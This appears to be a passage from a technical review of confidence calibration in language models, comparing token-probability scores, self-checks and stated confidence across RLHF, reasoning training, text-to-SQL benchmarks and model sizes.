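The exact numbers from Huang and colleagues may be unreliable because their tables are inconsistent. One table lists 50 confident errors for the base version of Qwen3-8B, and another lists 92. They also attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the parameters, but their counts don't support this for every model. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 108 after tuning without the chat template and 637 with it, so most of the increase came with the template. The template had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions.

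Another of their results shows how much the choice of score can matter. With a cut-off of 0.95, supervised fine-tuning appeared to cut a Mistral model's confident errors from 186 to 13. But the tuned model had started to write full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered its average token probability. With a cut-off of 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model.

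### Why stated confidence rises as well

Sharper token probabilities don't directly explain why a model would write "95%" more often. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in reward models, which score replies during RLHF in place of human judges.

Researchers added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to each reply in pairs taken from a standard test of reward models. When the two replies differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher confidence score, even if the reply was bad. Giving the better reply a low confidence score and the worse one a high score made the reward models choose the worse one far more often.

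They also compared two tuned models with their versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the earlier versions' confidence scores varied widely, while those of the versions trained with PPO or DPO were mostly high.

The link between the two findings is plausible but indirect. Leng and colleagues note that the data for training reward models generally contain no requests for confidence scores. In their experiments, ordinary PPO made stated confidence less well calibrated even though none of its training prompts included such a request, so the reward model's preference for high numbers can't have directly caused the change. Perhaps the reward model also gives higher scores to a confident tone, and the language model carries that tone over to the numbers it states.

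For token probabilities, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* proposes a different cause, preference collapse. Preference training makes a model favour certain replies too strongly over acceptable alternatives, and this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter. The preference-trained models in that study had ECEs of 14% to 20%.

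Neither explanation accounts for ownership bias, but a broader argument in *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) might. Standard training scores each reply separately, so it never penalises a model for giving incompatible replies to related prompts. A model could affirm four competing options, or rate the same answer differently depending on the speaker, without losing any reward.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

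RLVR has become the standard way to train reasoning models. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes these models as systematically overconfident because a reward for correctness doesn't teach calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the change in calibration during training in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a high-school competition.

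Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues used this version because higher accuracy alone can lower ordinary ECE. They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but 0.88 would be a surprisingly high average for a whole written solution, so they may have scored only part of the text or adjusted for length.

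They also claim to prove that the best policy under a right-or-wrong reward puts all its probability on a single correct solution. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns the same reward. The best policy can therefore concentrate on one solution but doesn't have to.

The experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the theory less strongly than their abstract suggests. They further trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO or DPO, and measured confidence by label probabilities on four tasks and Boolean self-checks on three.

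| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration improved slightly with both methods, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy. But the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't measure how much that first round harmed calibration.

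Reinforcement learning can also change when confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, one with reinforcement learning, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model attempts the problems itself and the larger model guides it token by token. Their confidence score measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, which is related to sequence probability but not the same.

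Before reasoning began, the confidence score predicted which problems the model would solve with an average AUROC of 0.594 for the original model and 0.320 for the reinforcement learning version. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than chance, so the reinforcement learning version was usually more confident about the problems it would fail. This is unlikely to be noise from the small competition sets, because its AUROC was only 0.255 on the 500 problems in MATH500.

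The reinforcement learning model's confidence after reasoning was the most useful of the three models'. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the highest average confidence and took the most common answer among them. This raised the model's accuracy to 62.8%, from 57.4% when all its solutions were included in the vote. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% for the supervised model and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one.

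## Long answers: the text-to-SQL comparison

A database query can run to dozens of tokens, and one wrong token can spoil it. SQL, or Structured Query Language, is the standard language for getting information out of databases. If a database has a table of singers with their names and ages, the query

SELECT name FROM singer WHERE age > 30

returns the names of all singers over 30. In text-to-SQL, someone asks "Which singers are over 30?" and a model writes the query. To do this, the model needs the schema, which lists the tables in the database, the columns in each table and the links between tables.

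A wrong query often runs without any error message, and a user who doesn't know SQL can't spot the mistake. A company could use a confidence score to decide which queries to run automatically and which to send to an expert.

### Two benchmarks and 31 databases

Ramachandran and Sarawagi used two public benchmarks, taking 1,034 questions about 20 databases from Spider and 1,534 questions about 11 databases from BIRD, for a total of 31 schemas. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes BIRD as having messier data and often needing more complex queries. Each BIRD question also comes with a hint that links its wording to values in the database.

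CodeS, a 7B model built for SQL, and GPT-4 wrote the queries, although the paper prints the API name of a GPT-3.5 model beside GPT-4. A query counted as right if it returned the same results as the reference query, in any order. GPT-4 was right on 77.6% of Spider and 43.1% of BIRD, and CodeS on 59.1% and 19.6%.

Ramachandran and Sarawagi computed token probabilities with four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, CodeS and Codestral (a 22B code model). They combined the probabilities by taking the product, minimum, arithmetic mean and geometric mean. They ran the Boolean self-check with both Llama 3.1 models, CodeLlama 7B and GPT-4, and the probability self-check with GPT-4 only.

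They then rescaled every score with Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They divided the databases into five groups, fitted the rescaling on one group and tested it on the other four, so no schema appeared in both the fitting and test data. This is similar to a company having queries marked for correctness on some databases but not on a new one.

### The product against the self-check

The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is guessing.

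| Model and score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, product | 78.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama 8B, Boolean self-check | 48.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama 70B, product | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama 70B, Boolean self-check | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B, Boolean self-check | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4, Boolean self-check | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4, probability self-check | 59.8 | 58.4 |

With Llama 8B, the product did far better than the self-check, which did no better than guessing on Spider. With Llama 70B, Ramachandran and Sarawagi call the two methods comparable. That is fair for Spider, where the methods are 0.7 points apart, but the self-check leads by 4.9 points on BIRD. With this many queries, the BIRD gap is probably more than noise, though the queries cover only 11 databases.

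"Comparable" describes the calibration results better than the ranking results. After rescaling, both of the 70B model's scores had an ECE of 7 to 9 percentage points on BIRD. But its self-check was better at ranking than sequence probability, and ranking matters more for finding the wrong queries.

Part of self-check's lead on BIRD may come from the prompts. The self-check prompt includes BIRD's hint, but the prompt for token probabilities, as printed in the appendix, doesn't. On Spider, which has no hints, the lead almost disappears. The hint can't explain the whole lead, though, because the 8B model's self-check prompt also included it and the model reached only 58.8.

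The prompt's wording may also have hurt the self-check. The printed prompt begins with an instruction to complete an SQL query "with no explanation", and only later shows the proposed query. A small model could easily confuse writing SQL with judging it, so a clearer prompt might have raised the 8B model's score.

On the same queries, GPT-4's self-check scored 10 to 12 points lower when the model wrote a probability than when it chose between two options. The study doesn't include the product of GPT-4's token probabilities, so it can't show whether either self-check was better than that measure.

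The phrase "just rescale" in the paper's title refers to model probabilities, and this step is essential. Before rescaling, the product was much worse calibrated than the self-check because multiplying dozens of probabilities had pushed nearly every score towards zero. With Llama 8B, the product had an ECE of 68.2 on Spider and 31.0 on BIRD, compared with 31.1 and 7.4 for the self-check. Rescaling brought the ECE of both methods to between 10 and 15 on Spider.

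Even after rescaling, scores may work better on some databases than on others. With Llama 70B, the product's AUROC on individual Spider databases ranged from 55.5 to 92.7. On BIRD, a cut-off of 0.9 accepted only 2.8% of the correct queries when the rescaling was based on other databases, and 8.7% when it was based on the same one.

### Which model wrote the queries

Ramachandran and Sarawagi describe the product as the model's own sequence probability. But in their appendix they give query-writing prompts only for GPT-4 and CodeS, and say they fed each finished query to the scoring models to collect token probabilities. The Llama models therefore seem to have written none of the queries they scored, so both the product and the "self-check" were assessments of another model's work.

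Judging from the raw ECE figures, the test set probably combined queries from GPT-4 and CodeS. When every confidence score is close to zero, ECE is close to the accuracy. The average accuracy of the two models was 68.4% on Spider and 31.4% on BIRD, almost exactly the ECE of the Llama models' token-probability products.

The minimum token probability had nearly the same ECE, 67.1 on Spider with Llama 8B, which means that the least likely token in a query had an average probability of about 0.01. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, would rarely produce a token with such a low probability.

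The comparison is still fair in that both methods scored the same queries. But it shows how best to use a Llama model to grade SQL it didn't write, which is a different problem from deciding how far to trust its own SQL. A model that misreads a question may give its wrong query a high probability and then repeat the misreading when it checks the query, while a second model checking the same query may not make that mistake.

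Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to predict whether an answer was right, using answers already marked right or wrong. Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at judging Llama 2 7B's own answers.

Combining queries from GPT-4 and CodeS also makes the AUROCs harder to interpret. Because GPT-4 was right more often, a score that only rated its queries above CodeS's would have an AUROC of about 61 on Spider and 64 on BIRD, without any information about which of GPT-4's queries were wrong. CodeS was the only model that computed token probabilities for its own queries, and it could have given them higher probabilities than GPT-4's, which were more often correct. That would help explain why its product of token probabilities had the lowest AUROC of the four models, 74.6 on Spider and 73.0 on BIRD.

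Liu and colleagues had Llama models score their own queries. The product's AUROC was 71.2 for the 8B model on Spider. On BIRD it was 69.1 for the 8B model and 66.5 for the 70B model. These figures are 5 to 8 points lower than Ramachandran and Sarawagi's. The studies differ in other ways, since Liu and colleagues used a different set of Spider questions and kept the most probable of 20 candidate queries. Still, the product may well be less informative when a model scores its own work.

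Liu and colleagues also tried perplexity, P(True) and stated confidence, and reported that rescaling worked about equally well with all of them. This gives less reason to expect the product to do much better than the other scores. However, the scores could still have differed in how well they ranked queries, even with similar calibration.

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) provides the best support for Ramachandran and Sarawagi. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder, with each model scoring the queries it had written. Scores based on token probabilities beat the Boolean self-check for all four models on both benchmarks. But the paper classes the self-check among methods that use only the model's text, so the check may have returned only "true" or "false" without a probability, in which case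 it could barely rank the queries.

The case for using token probabilities with small models therefore looks fairly strong, even when the model wrote the SQL. The good result for the 70B model's self-check is less certain to hold for SQL the model wrote itself, because Ramachandran and Sarawagi tested it only on other models' queries.

### Why multiplying works on SQL

The product had the highest AUROC of the four rules for every model on both benchmarks.

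| Model and benchmark | Product | Minimum | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Spider | 78.5 | 68.9 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 70B, Spider | 79.7 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 58.0 |
| CodeS, Spider | 74.6 | 63.6 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Codestral, Spider | 78.8 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama 8B, BIRD | 74.6 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama 70B, BIRD | 74.7 | 65.5 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| CodeS, BIRD | 73.0 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
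| Codestral, BIRD | 75.7 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 69.4 |

Ramachandran and Sarawagi rank the minimum second. This is true on Spider, but on BIRD both means beat it for three of the four models.

The product can work partly because SQL allows fewer harmless paraphrases than English. The language fixes the keywords and the schema fixes the names of tables and columns, so a low probability is less likely to reflect only a choice of wording. Still, Entezari Maleki and colleagues point out that a query means the same with keywords in upper or lower case, and with either != or <> for "not equal to". Reordering conditions often makes no difference either. Their best score leaves out tokens that can't affect the result and adds up the probabilities of equivalent forms.

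Another reason is that a single wrong token can make the whole query wrong. Liu and colleagues show a query that selected the shipment number instead of the invoice number. A low probability on that column name would sharply reduce the product of the token probabilities but hardly change their average.

The minimum did 8 to 14 points worse than the product, but the two should have done about equally well if this were the full explanation. The scoring models assigned a very low probability to at least one token in almost every query. That token may often have been harmless, perhaps because GPT-4 or CodeS formatted SQL differently than a Llama model would. In that case, the minimum depends only on a difference in style, while the product also includes the probabilities of all the other tokens.

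Length probably matters too, because the geometric mean, which has no length penalty, scored up to 21.7 points lower than the product on Spider. The penalty may help by ranking long queries lower, if models get more of them wrong, or dividing by length may dilute the effect of low-probability tokens. Ramachandran and Sarawagi didn't test length alone as a confidence score, so their results can't separate these two explanations.

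Entezari Maleki and colleagues found the average token probability more stable than the product, especially on long and complex queries, and recommend the product mainly for short ones. In Ramachandran and Sarawagi's study, however, the product also did better on BIRD's complex queries. The difference could come from who wrote the SQL, but neither study tested that.

### Does answer length decide which score wins?

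Ramachandran and Sarawagi suggest that self-checks did better in earlier studies because the answers were short. The earlier results fit this explanation only loosely. Tian and colleagues' Boolean self-check did badly even on very short answers, and Ramachandran and Sarawagi didn't try the several-guess prompts that had worked best.

Their own results also count against the length explanation. The 8B and 70B models scored queries of the same length, but the self-check failed with the 8B model and did well with the 70B model. Self-checks also did relatively better on BIRD, where queries are more complex, although they should have done relatively worse there if length were the problem. The 8B self-check's deficit shrank from 29.6 points on Spider to 15.8 on BIRD, and the 70B self-check's lead grew. BIRD's hints may have caused some of that change.

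Self-checks were also weak when models answered questions about tables directly, without SQL. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* presents that result as matching the text-to-SQL one.

Code generation is a better test, because the same models can write a single line or a whole function. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Codex and the 16B CodeGen2. The models completed one line in each of 1,988 functions from real Python projects, and wrote whole functions for HumanEval and MBPP, two similar sets of short problems. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests.

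They report a skill score, which compares a method's Brier score with that of a constant equal to the overall accuracy:

Skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant)

A skill of 0 means the method is no better than the constant, and 1 is perfect. These results are after Platt scaling.

| Model and task | Product | Arithmetic mean | Boolean self-check | Probability self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
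| GPT-3.5, one line | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Codex, one line | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen2, one line | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Codex, MBPP | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The self-checks were useless on single lines, but on whole functions GPT-3.5's Boolean self-check was about as good as the product. The length explanation predicts the opposite, since functions are longer. Perhaps a complete function with a description is easier to judge than one line from a large project, where the right answer may depend on code outside the prompt. For CodeGen2, no score had a skill above 0.04 on functions.

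Spiess and colleagues also tested the number of characters as a confidence score. Its skill was never above 0.01 after rescaling, so length alone doesn't explain the product's success on code. That makes length alone a less likely explanation for SQL too, though SQL queries may differ from Python here.

The self-check's failure on single lines was also fixable. Spiess and colleagues added five earlier completions, each marked right or wrong, to GPT-3.5's prompt. Choosing the five most similar to the current task raised the Boolean self-check's skill from 0 to 0.15 after rescaling, about double that of the token scores, while choosing five at random didn't help.

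Length strongly affects the product's scale. For GPT-3.5, the raw product had an ECE of 0.63 on HumanEval and 0.71 on MBPP. These values are close to the model's accuracies of 65% and 72%, which means the scores were close to zero, as they were on SQL. When Spiess and colleagues fitted the rescaling on single lines and applied it to functions, the product's average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. The marked answers used to rescale a product should therefore be similar in length to the new answers.

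Token probabilities work less well as confidence scores for free-form text. Kapoor and colleagues removed the options from MMLU questions, so that models had to write their own answers, and found that perplexity generally did not predict correctness. With the options included, the probability of the chosen option worked well, and it worked better in more accurate models. Perplexity already adjusts for length, so the main problem here is probably that a right answer can be phrased in many ways.

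Self-checks weren't a good substitute on the same questions. Without training, they were poorly calibrated, and their AUROC improved only slightly in more accurate models. They were also weak on code, where three 7B models had AUROCs of 47 to 66 on 62 easy programming problems, though one model solved only two of the problems.

Kapoor and colleagues found no consistent relationship between answer length and their trained models' confidence scores. They regard this as essential, because a right answer shouldn't get a lower score just for being long. But this is clearly an advantage only if long answers are right as often as short ones. If models make more mistakes in long SQL queries, accurate confidence scores should be lower for those queries on average.

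### Which tokens to count after long reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before a short answer such as "42". One can calculate confidence from the answer's tokens alone or from the whole response, and the two scores measure different things.

The answer's tokens give p(answer | question, reasoning), the probability of the answer given the reasoning that the model has just written. The probability that the model would reach this answer at all is an average over everything it might have reasoned:

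p(answer | question) = Σ over reasonings of p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to Canberra in 70% of attempts and to Sydney in 30%, and the model then writes whichever answer it reached with a probability of 0.99. Confidence based on the answer's tokens is 0.99 in both cases. Summing over every possible line of reasoning gives Canberra a probability of about 0.7. No one can compute that sum in full, but a sampled label probability estimates it.

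*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows this happening in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. As the model reasoned through visual maths problems, the probability of its eventual answer rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the two choices on maths word problems, using five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of them. Both token scores are arithmetic means. GSMHard is harder than GSM8K.

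| Model and problems | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole response | Boolean self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 |

For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on both sets because, once it had finished reasoning, the model assigned a probability close to 1 to every final answer, including the wrong ones.

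The arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer's tokens in all 15 combinations of model and question set. The geometric mean over the whole response did better in 14. Some of this improvement may occur only because including less certain tokens lowers the average, which reduces overconfidence. On GSMHard, the Llama model's average confidence was still about 0.8, although only 35% of its answers were right.

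Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence that the reasoning contains useful information. They tracked the running average of token probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B's responses to GSM8K. Responses that ended in right and wrong answers began with similar averages, which diverged as small differences added up, with no single token revealing the error.

The self-check did worse than at least one of the whole-response means in 13 of the 15 combinations. Both exceptions were with Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Ma and colleagues also added the self-check directly to the end of the original response, which cut the number of tokens to process by 88% and left ECE about the same.

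Averaging over a whole response can also hide a mistake. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) found that average confidence separates right from wrong reasoning quite well, but warns that confident passages can mask uncertain ones in the middle. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) therefore uses only the least likely 10% of tokens. The resulting rankings barely differed from those based on the average logprob of the full response (correlation 0.983). Tokens with a probability near 1 have a logprob near 0, so the unlikely tokens already account for most of the average.

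In Ma and colleagues' results, the geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean for all five models on GSMHard, where mistakes were most common. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity to doubtful steps may also explain this result.

The product of token probabilities did best on SQL but is riskier for long reasoning. Responses can differ in length by hundreds of tokens, so the product may mainly rank them by how long the model reasoned. Any score based on the whole response also requires token probabilities for the reasoning, which the leading commercial services don't return.

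## How the comparison changes with model size

The SQL results suggest using token probabilities with a small model and considering a self-check only with a large one. On Spider, Ramachandran and Sarawagi's self-check did far worse than the product of token probabilities with Llama 8B, but about equally well with Llama 70B. To know whether this pattern holds elsewhere, we need to ask separately whether self-checks improve as models grow and whether they improve faster than token probabilities, which may also be getting better.

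The second question is about the self-check's lead:

Lead = AUROC of the self-check − AUROC of token probability

For two Qwen models on TruthfulQA, the self-check's AUROC is roughly 0.62 with the small model and 0.67 with the large one, while sequence probability's rises from roughly 0.63 to 0.74. The self-check improves with size but falls further behind sequence probability, from 0.01 to 0.07, so there is less reason to use it with the large model. The self-check can also gain on sequence probability without improving, if sequence probability gets worse.

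### Base models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested the Boolean self-check on four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had the same training setup, so they differed mainly in size. Each model answered trivia questions, did arithmetic, solved word problems, filled in missing words in stories and wrote Python functions, then checked its own answers.

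Self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. Calibration without worked examples mostly improved too, but was still poor at 52 billion parameters. Adding twenty worked examples largely corrected this, but they came from the same test as the questions, so anyone copying the method needs some answers already marked right or wrong.

The study's Brier scores are hard to compare across model sizes because they depend partly on how often a model is right. On arithmetic, word problems and code, the score did not fall as the models grew, but the self-check may still have improved. The smallest models got almost everything wrong, and a model that is right 2% of the time can get a Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer a confidence of 0. A model that is right half the time can't get below 0.25 by giving every answer the same confidence.

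The other measure has the opposite problem. Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy of those that the self-check scored above 0.5. The gap widened with model size, which they took as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the gap can widen even if checking doesn't improve. Suppose a self-check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones at every model size. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy from 2% to 7.5% for a weak model and from 50% to 80% for a stronger one.

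The most informative experiment had models of each size check answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges regardless of which model wrote the answers, and answers from smaller models were easier for every model to judge. So when models check their own answers, larger ones are better judges but have harder answers to check. In this study, larger models were still better at judging their own answers, so the improvement in judging outweighed the added difficulty.

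In the SQL comparison, both Llama models checked the same queries, so the 70B model had the advantage of size without having to judge its own answers, which would be harder to check. Its gain over the 8B model might well be smaller if each model checked its own SQL.

Kadavath and colleagues don't show whether the self-check's lead grew with model size. Their average-loss results concern which questions a model could answer, not whether a particular sampled answer was right. In another part of the study, on a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, the token probability of the chosen option letter also became better calibrated with size in almost all cases.

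### Five models on multiple-choice questions

Phalod measured the lead directly in May 2026, using five open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions.

The models did not write their answers. Phalod added each option's text to the prompt in turn and computed the sum of its token logprobs, then picked the option with the highest sum. The confidence score was that option's share of the total:

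Confidence = exp(sum for the chosen option) / Σ over options of exp(sum for that option)

The score compared with the self-check is the chosen option's sequence probability divided by the combined sequence probability of all the options. It is probably a stronger baseline than raw sequence probability, because a question whose options are all long doesn't automatically get a low score. Phalod also tried a version with averages instead of sums, and used a Boolean self-check to judge the option with the highest average.

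The table gives AUROC with the default self-check prompt. Phalod calculated the leads before rounding.

| Model | Self-check, ARC | Summed likelihood, ARC | Lead, ARC | Self-check, TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood, TruthfulQA | Lead, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.525 | 0.537 | −0.012 | 0.363 | 0.503 | −0.141 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.765 | 0.693 | +0.071 | 0.548 | 0.634 | −0.086 |
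| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.759 | 0.693 | +0.066 | 0.608 | 0.659 | −0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.886 | 0.753 | +0.134 | 0.667 | 0.742 | −0.075 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.463 | 0.533 | −0.069 | 0.494 | 0.578 | −0.084 |

On ARC, the self-check led sequence probability by 0.07 even with the 1.5B Qwen model, which is evidence against the idea that only large models can check their own answers. The lead grew to 0.13 with the 7B model. The lead over averaged likelihood grew more, from 0.21 to 0.33, because averaged likelihood scored about 0.56 with both models. A study that compared the self-check only with averaged likelihood would have reported a much larger benefit from self-checking and a larger effect of model size.

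On TruthfulQA, the self-check had a lower AUROC than summed likelihood in every model. From the smaller to the larger Qwen model, the self-check's AUROC rose by 0.12 and that of summed likelihood rose by 0.11, so the gap hardly changed. With the prompt that asked the model to audit the answer, the gap grew from 0.013 to 0.078.

Phalod argues that size alone doesn't explain how well self-checks work, because the DeepSeek model was the largest of the five and its self-check did no better than guessing on either set. The conclusion is probably right, but this model is weak evidence for it. It answered only 27.8% of the four-option ARC questions correctly, and guessing would give about 25%. Its developers had trained it on reasoning written by a larger model, but the test didn't allow it to reason. A model that can't pick the right option in this format is unlikely to recognise it in a similar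 one. TinyLlama was also near chance on ARC, at 27.9%. The comparison on ARC is therefore meaningful only for the other three models, and the self-check ranked answers better than sequence probability in all three.

The two methods also scored different answers, because summed likelihood was used to select answers as well as score them. This explains how the self-check could have the higher AUROC but the worse AURC (0.298 against 0.273) for the 1.5B Qwen model on ARC. The answers selected by summed likelihood were presumably correct more often, which improves AURC but not AUROC.

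Even for the 7B model, the better method on ARC depended on how many answers were kept. The self-check had a lower error rate among the most confident half (12.1%, compared with 14.8% for summed likelihood) but a higher one among the most confident 80% (27.1%, compared with 23.5%). The fairest comparison would be to run the self-check on the options that summed likelihood chose, but Phalod reports no such test.

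Better ranking did not bring better calibration. On ARC, the 7B model's self-check had an ECE of 0.239 with the default prompt and 0.252 with the audit prompt, compared with 0.155 for summed likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the self-check's ECE rose from 0.307 in the smaller Qwen model to 0.351 in the larger one, although its AUROC improved. Phi-2 had the best-calibrated self-check, with an ECE of 0.064 on ARC and 0.073 on TruthfulQA. Phi-2 is a base model, so post-training may have mattered more here than size.

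### From a 3B model to GPT-4.1

Kapikiran and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that self-checks are about as reliable in small models as in large ones. They tested four open-weight models and GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. The models wrote their own answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams.

The table gives the lead of a single Boolean self-check over sequence probability, in points of AUROC.

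| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | +0.2 | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (about 4B) | +16.1 | +14.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +16.3 | +6.3 | +6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −11.8 | −14.3 | −24.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | +22.9 | +5.7 | +0.6 |

The lead was far larger with GPT-4.1 than with the 3B model on TruthfulQA, but slightly smaller on the other two sets. Size doesn't explain all the variation on TruthfulQA either, since the lead was 16 points larger with Gemma than with Ministral, although the two models are almost the same size.

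On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's self-check also beat its sequence probability largely because sequence probability did worse than guessing. The self-check itself ranked answers slightly less well than Gemma's and Qwen's did. Length-normalised likelihood did better than sequence probability in most cases. On MedMCQA, it beat the self-check in all five models, by 1.8 to 23.9 points.

GPT-OSS-120B is the obvious exception in the table. Its self-check AUROCs were 50.9, 50.6 and 50.0, while its sequence probability AUROCs were 62.7, 64.9 and 74.3. The same self-check prompt gave AUROCs of 65.0, 57.3 and 61.6 when Kapikiran and colleagues applied it to four sampled answers and kept the one with the highest score, so the lower results don't show that a 120B model can't judge answers. Three AUROCs so close to 50 suggest that the single check gave almost every answer the same score, perhaps because this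 reasoning model doesn't normally start its reply with a letter.

The claim that reliability is roughly stable across model sizes applies to the best confidence score for each model and question set, not to the self-check alone. A likelihood score was the best method for GPT-OSS-120B on all three sets and for GPT-4.1 on MedMCQA. The 3B model was a clear exception to this stability on TruthfulQA, where its best AUROC was 61.8, while the other four models reached 69 to 73.

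The sampled version of the self-check is a fairer test of GPT-OSS-120B, and its results reverse the SQL pattern. On MMLU, it beat sequence probability by 3.4 to 15.2 points for the three smallest models but trailed it by 7.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.8 for GPT-4.1. On MedMCQA, it led by 3.3 to 5.3 points for the smallest models and trailed by 12.7 and 4.3 points for the two largest.

These leads are imprecise because the two methods scored different answers. The single self-check scored the answer the model wrote by always taking the likeliest token, while sequence probability selected one of four sampled answers. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, 65.0% of the likeliest-token answers were right, compared with 71.9% of those selected by sequence probability. For Ministral, the figures were much closer, at 36.5% and 37.6%. Part of the difference between the two models' leads could therefore come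 from the answers being scored. GPT-OSS-120B also graded every model's answers, including its own, which may have affected GPT-OSS-120B's own results.

Still, the study supports a modest version of its conclusion. On MMLU, the single self-check had an AUROC of 66.9 for the 3B model and 62.2 for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly. This is compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models judge better, because GPT-4.1 was judging its own answers, and the mistakes in them may be harder to spot.

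### Why larger models look better calibrated

Most other comparisons across sizes use stated confidence instead of a self-check. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. The results for the Qwen2.5 family on ARC-Challenge are below.

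| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Shen attributes the large fall in ECE to larger models' higher accuracy rather than to a change in their stated confidence. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets. Small models reported high confidence even though most of their answers were wrong. Larger models reported similar confidence but were right more often, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

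A model that wrote "90" after every answer would show nearly the same trend. Its ECE would be 0.56 at the 0.5B model's accuracy and 0.02 at the 14B model's, and its AUROC would be 0.5 throughout. This is a good reason to distrust any claim about model size that relies on ECE alone.

AUROC rose slowly with size in the Qwen family. In the Llama family it was almost flat on ARC, at 0.531 for the 1B model, 0.533 for the 3B and 0.538 for the 8B. The 12B Gemma model got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was only 0.509. The highest AUROC across all the models and both datasets was 0.655.

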